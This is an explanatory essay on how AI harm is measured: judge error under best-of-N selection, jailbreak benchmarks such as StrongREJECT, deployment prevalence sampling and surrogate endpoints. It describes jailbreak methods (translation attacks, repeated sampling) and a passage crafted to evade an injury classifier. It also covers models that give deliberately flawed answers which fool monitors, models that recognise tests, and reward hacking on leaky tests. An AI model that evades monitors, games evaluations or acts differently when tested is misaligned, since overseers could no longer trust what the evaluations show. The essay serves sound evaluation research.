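Researchers usually measure a judge's error rates on responses that were not selected by score. But an attack may generate thousands of responses and keep the one the judge scores highest, a training process may reward a model for low scores, and a researcher may study only the responses that a judge flagged. Selecting for high scores favours harmful responses, but it also favours harmless responses that the judge wrongly scores high.

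A simple model shows how much of a high score may be error. Suppose a response's score is its actual harm plus an error, and the two vary independently and follow bell curves. If a response scores x points above average, its expected harm is only

x × (variance of harm) / (variance of harm + variance of error)

points above average, and the rest is error. If harm and error vary equally, error makes up half of the excess. If someone picks the top score from 392 responses to one request, and nearly all of them are refusals, harm hardly varies, so the excess is almost entirely error.

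### When one false flag counts as a success

Many attack studies try each request repeatedly and count a success if the judge flags any of the responses. Suppose a model always refuses, and the judge has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each refusal. The chance of at least one false flag in N tries is 1 − 0.99ᴺ, which is about 40% for 50 tries and 98% for 392. With 392 tries, the model would have a 98% attack success rate without producing anything harmful. A model that gave a harmful response 1% of the time would also score 98% with a perfect judge, so this rate doesn't distinguish the two models.

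The table uses an invented test of 100 requests. The model responds harmfully to 20 of them half the time and always refuses the other 80. The judge has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and the study stops retrying a request once the judge flags a response as harmful.

| Tries per request | True success rate | Measured success rate | Flagged responses that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 91% |
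| 10 | 20% | 28% | 71% |
| 50 | 20% | 52% | 38% |
| 392 | 20% | 98% | 20% |

With one try, the rate measured by the judge is almost exactly right, but with 392 it is nearly five times the true rate, even though the judge's error rates are the same. Nearly all of the 20 vulnerable requests succeed within ten tries. After that, almost every new "success" is a false positive on a request that the model always refuses.

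The size of this effect depends on whether the false flags are independent. If one request in ten had a 10% chance of a false flag on each try and the rest had no chance, the average would still be 1%, but false successes could never exceed 10% of requests, however many tries were made. Real judges probably fall between these cases. Researchers could check where their judge falls by running it on many harmless responses to the same request.

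*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) describes filters that discard common kinds of false alarm so that the search does not stop at one. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. In the invented test, 392 tries would produce about four flags on a request the model always refuses and about 178 on a vulnerable one, so requiring 20 flags would separate them almost perfectly. But that rule would miss a request that draws a dangerous response only once or twice in 392 tries, and it would fail if the judge kept making the same mistake on the same request.

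### Best-of-many and single-try rates

Single-try and best-of-many rates measure different quantities, so they would differ even with a perfect judge. A best-of-many rate is a reasonable measure of the risk from a patient attacker who can recognise a working answer. But it is a mistake to compare one attack's best-of-many rate with another's single-try rate, as in the 89% versus 31% comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise.

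The attack that scored 89% varied the settings that control how randomly a model chooses its words. To find out whether the settings themselves made the model more vulnerable, Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 responses to each of the original study's 100 requests at each of its 49 settings. The single-try success rate stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, but the best-of-49 rate rose as the settings became more random.

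Randomness spread the successes over more requests. Suppose that at one setting, 20 of 100 requests always succeed and 80 never do. Both the single-try rate and the best-of-49 rate are 20%. At a more random setting, 15 requests always succeed and each of the other 85 succeeds about 6% of the time. The single-try rate is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is about 96%, because a request with a 6% chance per try nearly always succeeds at least once in 49 tries.

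The original attack used one classifier to pick the best response and a second to judge whether the attack had succeeded. Using separate classifiers might avoid favoring responses that the judge would wrongly count as successes. When Chouldechova and colleagues used the judge for both jobs, the success rate was only modestly higher. Perhaps most of the successes were genuine, or perhaps the two classifiers made the same mistakes, since the original team had trained them in the same way on similar data.

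To test the effect of repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues also sent each of 160 unmodified requests from a study of 17 jailbreaks to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, using a very random sampling setting. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The jailbreak study had reported 31% for a single try with unmodified requests and 88% for its best jailbreak, which also used about 50 tries. Most of its other jailbreaks scored below 60% on this model.

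The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. But the result suggests that some elaborate jailbreaks do no better than repeating the same question. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports a best-of-many rate for a new jailbreak show that it beats plain repetition.

The 83% is a useful baseline but a poor estimate of harm. Some of the 160 requests are harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten political requests. False flags can also build up over 50 tries, as they do in the invented test.

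### Do optimised attacks produce more harmful outputs?

How much a judge's errors affect the measured success rate depends on the attack. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the Best-of-N attack made up to 10,000 attempts per request, so the judge had many chances to flag a harmless response as harmful. Another attack used a judge's feedback to improve as it ran, while others didn't use the judge until the end. Best-of-N had the highest success rate before correction for precision and the lowest after it. We would expect this if repeated sampling had collected false positives, although the correction leaves out any harm that the judge missed.

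The researchers also tracked several attacks as they were optimised. Human ratings of harm stayed roughly flat in the later stages, when they should have risen if optimisation drew out worse content. The judges' scores did not rise consistently either, and the outputs did not become easier to judge. One explanation the paper supports is that these attacks work by breaking down a model's refusals, and that once the model answers, further optimisation does little to make the answer more harmful.

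The optimisation may still have produced more harmful outputs, because people rated only outputs that an automatic judge had already flagged. Suppose an attack raises the number of flagged outputs from 10 to 40 per 1,000, and 22% of them are harmful both before and after. The average flagged output is as harmful as before, but the number of harmful outputs rises from about two to about nine per 1,000. So the flat ratings are good evidence that the later flagged outputs were no worse individually, but they provide little evidence about the total amount of harm.

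### Training a model to get better scores

Training can also select for a classifier's mistakes. Computer code is a clear example because researchers can check whether a program works. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines a training method in which a model writes a group of programs for each problem and is rewarded for those that pass automated tests. In 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one passing program, every rewarded program was wrong.

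The study did not find that the model got better at exploiting the faulty tests. The amount of reward going to wrong programs stayed flat in two of its three settings and fell in the third, though five runs per setting are too few to rule out a small increase. The training seems to have kept rewarding kinds of error that the model already made, without teaching it to make more of them.

In the DeepMind study *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tried three ways to make a language model less toxic. They removed documents with high Perspective API scores from its training data, used a second classifier to choose among up to four candidate outputs, and used a third to steer the model as it generated text. All three methods select for text that a classifier scores as harmless.

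They generated 25 continuations of each prompt and measured the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scored above 0.5 on Perspective API. Combining the methods reduced this share from 44% to 1% for non-toxic prompts and from 87% to 8% for toxic ones.

To check the scores against human judgement, the team had at least three raters read each of 300 continuations from every version of the model. The raters also found less toxicity on average, broadly in line with the scores, so the methods did reduce toxicity. But the remaining high scores had become much less reliable. Perspective API's score is supposed to be a probability, so more than three-quarters of the texts that score above 0.75 should be toxic. After the strongest interventions, the raters judged most of the texts in that range not toxic.

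Some of this happens because precision falls as toxic text becomes rarer. Selecting outputs by score also removes the toxic text that classifiers recognise most easily and leaves the text they tend to misclassify. For the model with the most heavily filtered training data, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay", which Dixon and colleagues had already found could trigger false alarms. A further fall in that model's score might only mean that its output no longer mentioned gay people. Welbl and colleagues say it is unclear whether reducing the score further would make the text less toxic to human readers.

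The filtering made the models worse at predicting text in general, especially text about marginalised groups and text in African American English. The toxicity score did not measure this decline, and it also gave a misleading comparison between dialects. After filtering, 22% of prompts in African American English produced at least one high-scoring continuation, compared with 14% of prompts in white-aligned English. Human raters found similar, low levels of toxicity for both, although they read only 100 continuations in each dialect.

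The hypothetical health chatbot's developer could run into the same problem by having the chatbot write several drafts of each reply and sending the one with the lowest harm score. The classifier would then flag almost none of the sent replies, even if it were useless, because the developer had already thrown out the drafts it flagged. If the classifier scored drafts that mention heart attacks higher than drafts that recommend rest, choosing the lowest score would make dangerous advice more common.

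### Answers that only sound harmful

A model can also produce text that a judge flags but that would not help anyone do harm. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2026) found that some advanced models respond to harmful requests with answers that sound dangerous but contain subtle errors that make them harmless. These answers fooled every output-only jailbreak monitor the team tested. More capable models were better at producing them. The tendency to respond this way varied unpredictably, even among models from the same family, and the team found no apparent cause.

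An attack that keeps whatever a judge flags may therefore collect convincing but useless answers. The measured success rate would then overstate the danger to the public, and it could make one model look worse than another only because that model's useless answers are more convincing. Human labels might not fix this, since subtle errors can fool raters who don't know the subject. The rate might still fairly measure compliance.

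Panfilov and colleagues reliably detected these answers with *linear probes*, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) instead of its output. They checked the probes on tasks with verifiable answers. Probes are promising for developers, but an outside evaluator who sees only the text can't use them. If a developer trained a model using the probe's scores, the model might also learn to evade the probe.

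Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Honeypots*, use such answers as a defence. They train models so that, if an attack gets past a refusal, the model is more likely to give useless instructions than useful ones. In one illustration, the first step in building malware is to tap the Ctrl key three times. The training penalises both kinds of answer but ranks the useful kind as worse. It lowered attack success rates in most of the settings they tested.

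Commonly used judges often flag these useless answers as harmful, so two models with the same success rate could pose very different risks. To measure usefulness, Simko and colleagues used a stronger language model as a judge and told it to count such answers as not actionable. Its verdicts are probably more accurate than the usual ones, but they are still a proxy for whether a person could do harm with the answer.

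### A low error rate and people searching for mistakes

Judges overstate the harm in useless answers, but classifiers can also miss harmful text. People who look for these misses may find them quickly, even if the classifier almost never misses harm in ordinary text. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested this with fiction. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) built a classifier to keep injuries out of a model's stories. It rejected any continuation that it judged to have more than about a 0.2% chance of containing an injury. This threshold also rejected about a quarter of the harmless continuations, but the model could write another.

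The team tested the classifier on 100,033 ordinary passages, of which 2,447 contained an injury. It missed two of these, a recall of 99.9%. From its false positive rate of 25.5%, we calculate that filtering reduced the share of passages with an injury from about one in 41 to about one in 36,000. By the usual measures, the filter was extremely reliable.

Ziegler and colleagues then paid contractors to look for injuries that the classifier would miss. They took 20 minutes on average to find one, or 13 minutes with software that helped them reword passages. Someone reading the ordinary test passages at random would have needed to read about 50,000 for each miss.

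The team trained new versions of the classifier on the mistakes that people had found, a technique called *adversarial training*. The contractors then needed 44 minutes to find a mistake without the software and 26 minutes with it. All the versions missed two or three of the 2,447 ordinary injuries. The ordinary test therefore did not show how easy the first version was to fool, or that the training had made the classifier harder to fool.

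The paper describes the contractors' software as accepting any passage to which the classifier gave less than a 5% chance of injury, a much easier threshold to meet than the final filter's 0.2%. The search times may therefore understate how long it takes to get past the final filter. But after publication, a member of the team spent about 40 minutes using the software to write a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, low enough to pass the final filter too.

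Ziegler later wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (posted under the username dmz, 2022) that the classifier was not robust and that the project's first announcement had been too positive. Most of the contractors' examples were borderline, such as a remark implying that someone had been hurt the day before, so training on them did little to prevent the worst failures. Ziegler also suspected that much of the apparent improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise telltale signs of the contractors' examples. If so, different people searching for mistakes might have found them as quickly as before.

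Ziegler and colleagues suggest measuring how often a classifier fails on examples written to fool it, and how long people take to find a new failure, when a single failure could be catastrophic. Both results depend on the skill, tools and incentives of the people looking for failures, so they are more useful for comparing classifiers under the same conditions than for estimating how often harm will occur. Most of the health chatbot's users would not be trying to fool its classifier, so the error rate on ordinary conversations would matter more to its developer. That would change if the developer trained the chatbot to get low scores, because the chatbot could learn to produce outputs that the classifier misjudges, even if nobody was trying to fool it.

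## How can harm be measured in a live deployment?

The success rate in an attack study depends on which requests the researchers choose, whereas in a live deployment the users decide what to ask. A company that wants to know how often its product does harm must still decide what to count, and then find rare cases among millions of ordinary ones.

### Messages, conversations, users or views

Suppose that in one week the hypothetical health chatbot sends 100,000 responses in 20,000 conversations with 10,000 users. Fifty responses contain dangerous advice, and they reach 40 users in one conversation each. The harm rate is 0.05% of responses, 0.2% of conversations or 0.4% of users. If five heavy users had received all 50 responses, the share of harmful responses would be the same, but the share of users affected would fall to 0.05%.

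The share of users who receive bad advice also depends on the period measured. It is usually higher over a month than over a week because each user has more chances to receive bad advice. Rates also drift over time. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in OpenAI's ChatGPT. The median variation while one model was in use was larger than the median change from one model to the next, although OpenAI also adjusted the models' instructions during that time. Someone who compares the week before an update with the week after could easily mistake ordinary drift for an effect of the update.

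On a platform where people share posts, one post may get a million views and another none. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest deals with this. It measures the share of views that go to posts that break a policy. If post j has Cⱼ views, and Yⱼ is 1 when it breaks the policy and 0 when it doesn't, then

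exposure-weighted prevalence = (sum of Cⱼ × Yⱼ) / (sum of Cⱼ).

If 10 of 1,000 posts break the policy, the unweighted rate is 1%. The rate weighted by views is 0.05% if those ten posts get 50 of 100,000 total views, but 20% if one of them spreads widely and brings their combined views to 20,000. Weighting by views changes little for a chatbot, because each response usually has one reader.

None of these rates reflects severity. A company could weight the cases, for example by counting one missed heart attack as 1,000 cases of needless worry, but it would have to justify that weight. Reporting a separate rate for each level of severity avoids the need for weights.

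### How score-guided sampling works

If 0.1% of conversations are harmful, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about one harmful conversation, too few to estimate a rate. Pinterest's five-step method finds more cases for the same amount of labelling.

1. Existing moderation models give each post a risk score. A post without a score gets a typical one, such as the day's median.
2. The system multiplies the post's views by its score plus a small constant. The result is the post's sampling weight. The constant ensures that even a post with a very low score has some chance of selection.
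3. The system draws posts at random, with probabilities proportional to their weights, and stores each probability.
4. A language model that can read images labels the sampled posts according to the written policy. The risk score has no influence on the label.
5. The system divides each sampled post's views by its selection probability, adds up the results for the posts that break the policy, and divides by the same sum for all sampled posts.

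The last step undoes the preference for risky posts. If pⱼ is the probability of drawing post j, a draw contributes Cⱼ × Yⱼ / pⱼ to the top of the fraction, and its average contribution is

sum of pⱼ × (Cⱼ × Yⱼ / pⱼ) = sum of Cⱼ × Yⱼ.

The probabilities cancel, so the average is the true number of violating views, however good or bad the scores are. The same is true of the bottom of the fraction. (A ratio of two unbiased estimates can be slightly biased, but this bias disappears as the sample grows.)

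For example, 100,000 of the health chatbot's conversations might include 100 harmful ones. For simplicity, each conversation counts once and there are only two risk scores.

| | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| Truly harmful | 80 | 20 |
| Conversations sampled | 500 | 500 |
| Harmful ones expected in the sample | 40 | 0.1 |
| Conversations that each sampled one represents | 2 | 198 |
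| Expected estimate of harmful conversations | 80 | 20 |

About 4% of the sample is harmful, but the reweighted estimate is 100 in 100,000 on average, which is the true rate of 0.1%.

A single sample can still give an estimate far from the true count. About nine in ten samples would contain no harmful conversations with low scores and would give an estimate near 80. Most of the others would contain one and give an estimate near 278. The standard error is about 64 conversations, compared with 100 for a simple random sample of the same size. The improvement is modest because a fifth of the harmful conversations had low scores.

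Relying too heavily on the score makes this problem worse. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, sampling by views and score gave a 95% interval about 46% narrower than sampling by views alone. When they raised the scores to the fourth power, a fifth of the sampled posts broke the policy, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score because a few posts that were unlikely to be sampled had very large weights. Making the scores less accurate widened the interval by up to 63%, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth.

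### Label errors after reweighting

A poor risk score makes the estimate less precise, but labelling errors bias it. As before, false positives cause most of the error when harm is rare. If the labelling model has 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the expected estimate in the example above rises from 100 harmful conversations to about 190.

Reweighting also makes some false flags count more than others. A false flag on a high-score conversation adds two conversations to the estimate, while one on a low-score conversation adds 198. About 39% of samples would contain at least one false flag on a low-score conversation, and a single one is enough to triple an estimate that would otherwise be near 80.

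Pinterest therefore treats a sudden rise as suspect until its experts have checked the flagged posts that most influence the estimate. It writes the labelling prompts mainly to keep false positives down, and measures the labeller's errors on a human-labelled subsample drawn with the same known probabilities. It normally reports the uncorrected rate, but applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false positive rate is more than about a tenth of the measured rate.

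Changing the labelling model could also change the reported rate, even if the posts stayed the same. In one policy area, individual models' recall ranged from 14 points below that of a single trained reviewer to 4 points above it. Pinterest keeps its actual prevalence and error rates confidential, so outsiders can't work out what share of its flags are false.

### A check that flagged nothing

*Catching One in Five* examines an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent is in commercial use, but the conversations came from a program that simulated customers. An automated check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human review confirmed 23 distinct defects in the same batch. The Rogan–Gladen correction does not help here, because it can only give a zero or negative estimate when the measured rate is zero.

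The "one in five" comes from other batches. In one of them, the check caught two of nine problems, or 22%, with a 95% interval from 6% to 55%. The pooled figure across batches was about 18%. Both figures are shares of *patterns*, meaning problems that recurred across several conversations, and the share of defective responses caught can be very different. For example, a check that catches a problem in only 20% of the conversations where it occurs has a 99% chance of catching it at least once in 20 such conversations.

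The paper illustrates what these figures might mean for a system that reports defects in 10% of cases. With a recall of about 20% and no false positives, the true defect rate would be about 50%. But this calculation applies a recall figure for patterns to a rate for individual cases, and nobody measured the false positive rate. The paper treats the result as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

The figures are also weak evidence of how well the language-model judge could recognise a defect, because the scores it gave each conversation had no effect on whether the conversation passed. The check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected fault in 125, and all 220 passed.

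Of those notes, 114 described faults in the order or its confirmation. The judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, and it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. In one case, a simulated customer mentioned a newly discovered dairy allergy and asked to confirm the order anyway. Whether the agent should have confirmed it depended on what was already in the basket, not on brand voice.

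Many of the 125 notes may have been false alarms. Two people who independently reviewed 80 conversations found defects in 15 and 9 of them, a much lower share, though the conversations may not have been comparable. Connecting the judge's notes to the check would have raised recall, but it might also have produced many false positives.

The health chatbot's developer could make a similar mistake by labelling each message in isolation. "Try to rest tonight" can be harmless or dangerous depending on a symptom the user mentioned ten messages earlier.

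### What AI companies have reported

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how often ChatGPT users show signs of distress or heavy attachment.

| Possible sign | Users active in a week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

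The definitions differ even within a row. For suicide, the user figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. OpenAI's definition of emotional reliance includes exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

These figures describe the users' condition, but a person in crisis may still receive an excellent response. How often the chatbot responds badly is a more relevant measure of the harm it causes. OpenAI estimated that an update had reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%, but did not say what share of responses still fell short.

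OpenAI gave no recall or false positive rate for its detectors. It said that useful recall requires tolerating some false positives, and that its estimates might change materially. The omission is serious because the reported rates are so low. A detector that wrongly flagged one message in 10,000 would produce a rate of 0.01% even if nobody showed signs of psychosis. If each user sent 50 messages a week and the errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 0.5% of users each week. OpenAI did report that clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, but they were rating the quality of responses, not how accurately the detectors found users in distress.

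Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere published more about their method in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). They used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025, rating several risks from "none" to "severe". About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Severe potential for *reality distortion*, in which the chatbot confirms delusional beliefs or supplies fabricated information, appeared in 0.076% of conversations.

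Over 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would fail only on the severe ones. The result is therefore very weak evidence that the severe rates are accurate. A cheaper model had first removed conversations that seemed irrelevant. It kept almost 90% of those with a moderate or severe rating on any measure, so the reported rates omit some real cases.

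An average over a whole product can also hide large differences between uses. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion in about 5% of conversations about health and wellness, but in under 1% of conversations about software development, which made up about 40% of use. A company with only a health chatbot should expect a rate closer to 5%.

Figures that sound alike may measure different things. Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) reports Anthropic's finding that 2.9% of conversations with Claude were "affective use". That figure measures a type of use, so it isn't comparable to OpenAI's figure of 0.15%, which is the share of users who seemed too attached. A classifier that Anthropic uses to show crisis resources also flags fiction about suicide, so counting its flags would overstate the number of users at risk.

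The question a language model is asked can also inflate the measured rate of harm. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that a model asked to name a problem in every conversation will find one, however minor. It recommends giving the model an explicit "nothing to report" option.

### Can a company predict the rate before release?

Difficult test cases give only a rough idea of how much a rate will change in real traffic. On OpenAI's tests for mental health emergencies, the share of inadequate responses fell from 73% to 8% with the October 2025 update, a reduction of 89%. OpenAI estimated a reduction of 65% in real traffic. For emotional reliance, the reductions were 94% on the tests and 80% in real traffic, and for suicide and self-harm they were 61% and 65%.

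Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the conversations in each set of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations.

They instead reuse real conversations. They cut off a conversation with the current model after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next response. A language model then grades the response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the same grader measures how often each kind occurs in real traffic. The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses.

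| Misbehaviour | Previous model, observed | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

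Across three releases, predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of this correlation arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are more common than others, a pattern also present in the previous model's rates. Using the published rates for all 20 categories, we calculate that the observed rates for GPT-5.4 had a correlation of 0.88 with the predictions and 0.87 with the previous model's rates. Williams and colleagues likewise found that their predictions were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change.

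The method was more useful when a rate did change. When the rate of a category of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's difficult test prompts. For a developer deciding whether to release a model, advance warning of a large increase may matter more than a precise rate. But the method gave no warning that encouragement of emotional reliance would more than double.

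The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how the model's tools behaved. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect simulation, no prediction would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. They made the final predictions after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the observed rates, and later corrected mistakes in the comparison.

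The rates observed after release also come from the grader. If the grader misses the same kind of harm before and after release, the prediction will look accurate even though both rates are too low. Agreement between the predicted and observed rates is good evidence that the simulation resembles real use, but not that the grader is accurate.

Outside researchers don't have a company's private conversations, but they can use public ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, applied the method to WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. On average, the predicted rates were within a factor of about three of the real ones. They were much less accurate for misbehaviour involving tools and longer tasks, which are uncommon in WildChat.

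### Harm that traffic measures miss

The sample used by Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. If people choose temporary chats for their most sensitive questions, the measured rate could be too low for those questions.

A sample can also be too small to contain the worst cases. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. A sample of 100,000 conversations with no failures is still compatible with a true failure rate of 0.003%, which would mean 3,000 failures a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations.

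For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues could analyse only one transcript at a time, so they could miss harm that builds up over many conversations. For example, a user who gradually stops making decisions without the chatbot might have a hundred conversations that each look fine.

User feedback doesn't reliably fill these gaps. Conversations that Sharma and colleagues classed as having moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of positive user ratings than average. A user may be very satisfied with a chatbot that has just confirmed their suspicions. At Pinterest, the prevalence of violating content correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

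The person harmed may not be the user. Sharma and colleagues describe conversations in which the chatbot called people in the user's life "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship. Those people could not give their side, and the transcript would not show any harm to them. The study also excluded users with malicious intent, because it was about harm to users. If a fraudster uses a chatbot to write one convincing email and sends it to 10,000 people, a conversation-level measure counts one harmful conversation, and a measure weighted by views inside the product counts one reader.

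Researchers also can't see most of the consequences that follow a conversation. Sharma and colleagues found signs in 0.048% of conversations that the user had adopted a distorted belief, such as having acted on it. They consider this a likely lower bound, since few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went wrong. Their reasoning is plausible, but the figure is a lower bound only if the classifier produced few false positives.

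## Can a text score predict consequences outside the text?

Transcripts rarely show what people did after a conversation, so anyone who uses a text score to measure injury assumes that worse text leads to more injuries. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for help hurting someone, and a judge flags the answer as harmful. An injury follows only if four more things happen.

1. The answer is correct. Instructions with a serious mistake in them usually fail.
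2. The answer adds something to what the user could already do. A user who could have found the same page with a search engine has gained very little.
3. The user acts on the answer, and has the skill and equipment to carry it out.
4. Nobody stops the user. A supplier might refuse an order, or a friend might call the police.

The probability of an injury is the product of these steps' probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps. With invented values of 50%, 20%, 1% and 50%, one flagged answer in 2,000 would lead to an injury. Nobody knows the real values, and they surely differ between a fake review and a bomb. A judge that reads only the text has some evidence about the first step, less about the second, and almost none about the other two.

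The hypothetical health chatbot causes harm when its advice is wrong, so the first step in the chain is reversed, but the rest is similar.

### StrongREJECT and empty jailbreaks

The first step often fails. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a published attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic and reportedly succeeded against GPT-4 43% of the time. The original paper showed the beginning of what looked like instructions for a bomb. When Souly and colleagues read full responses, they found mostly vague or incoherent text that nobody could have used.

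They built the StrongREJECT benchmark to give such answers low scores. Its judge is a language model that decides whether the response refuses the request, then rates from 1 to 5 how specific it is and how convincing. The two ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A response rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness gets (0.75 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.625. A willing but useless ramble gets 0, the same as a refusal.

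To test the judge, five people rated 1,361 responses from four models, and the team used the median rating of each response as the reference. The table shows how far the average scores of some judges were from the human average on the same 0-to-1 scale, and how well those judges ranked the jailbreaks used against GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| Judge | Average error | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
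| Word list | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 Judge | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI moderation | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT | +0.01 | 0.85 |

The word list overstated success by nearly half of the scale, and its ranking of the jailbreaks was closer to backwards than to right.

Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks make a model more willing to answer but also make its answers worse. They tested 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model trained to drop its refusals, so that any change in its scores had to come from the quality of its answers. They also gave GPT-4o harmless exam questions with the jailbreaks applied. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals in ordinary models tended to produce the worst answers. Many of the jailbreaks that earlier papers counted as successes therefore probably produced answers of little use.

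StrongREJECT comes closer to measuring usefulness than a word list does, but a convincing answer can still be wrong, as Panfilov and colleagues found with their models. The benchmark also provides little evidence about the second step. Souly and colleagues chose requests for which a person with internet access could write a good answer within an hour. This made the answers easy to check and safe to publish, but a perfect score may therefore represent no more than an hour saved.

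### Are jailbroken answers still empty?

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) checked whether jailbroken answers are correct without asking models anything dangerous. They made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics and biology, and then used eight jailbreaks to get past the refusals. The jailbreaks worked, but accuracy fell by as much as 92% on mathematics.

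A word list can still give badly wrong results on such answers. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested three models with an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The attack succeeded in 96.0% of cases according to keyword matching, but in 2.7% according to a language model that followed StrongREJECT's instructions. The researchers read one model's 50 final responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which clearly helps nobody. Most responses in the study have no human labels, so the accuracy of the 2.7% figure is unknown.

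However, stronger models lose less performance when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 model lost an average of 33.1% of its performance on biology benchmarks when jailbroken, while the much more capable Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7%. The share of flagged answers with no useful content can therefore differ between models. A researcher who estimated that share on a weak model and applied it to a strong one would underestimate the danger.

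### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have long faced this problem. A drug trial that waits for patients to die or have strokes can take years, so researchers often measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure. They call this a *surrogate endpoint*.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out a condition for a good surrogate, which is that it must capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. Put another way, once we know a patient's value on the surrogate, learning which treatment they received should tell us nothing more about what will happen to them. In symbols,

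P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate).

The condition fails if the treatment also affects the outcome other than through the surrogate. It is much stricter than correlation. Patients with a bad surrogate value may die more often, yet a treatment that improves the value may not save any lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is the classic example of a surrogate failing. Heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were known to be at greater risk of death, and doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The trial enrolled 1,498 survivors after encainide or flecainide had suppressed their extra beats, then randomly assigned them to one of the drugs or a placebo. Although the drugs improved the surrogate, they more than doubled the death rate. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died (8.3%), compared with 26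 of the 743 on the placebo (3.5%).

In AI evaluation, the treatment is a new version of the system, the surrogate is the text score, and the outcome is what happens to people. The equivalent question is whether changes in the text score between versions predict changes in the outcome.

A text score can improve even when an update causes harm outside the text. Suppose a developer trains a health chatbot to decline all questions about chest pain. The classifier flags fewer conversations because the chatbot no longer gives bad advice about it. But the chatbot also stops telling people to call an ambulance, and some users who would have called one now wait, which is a harm the score doesn't capture.

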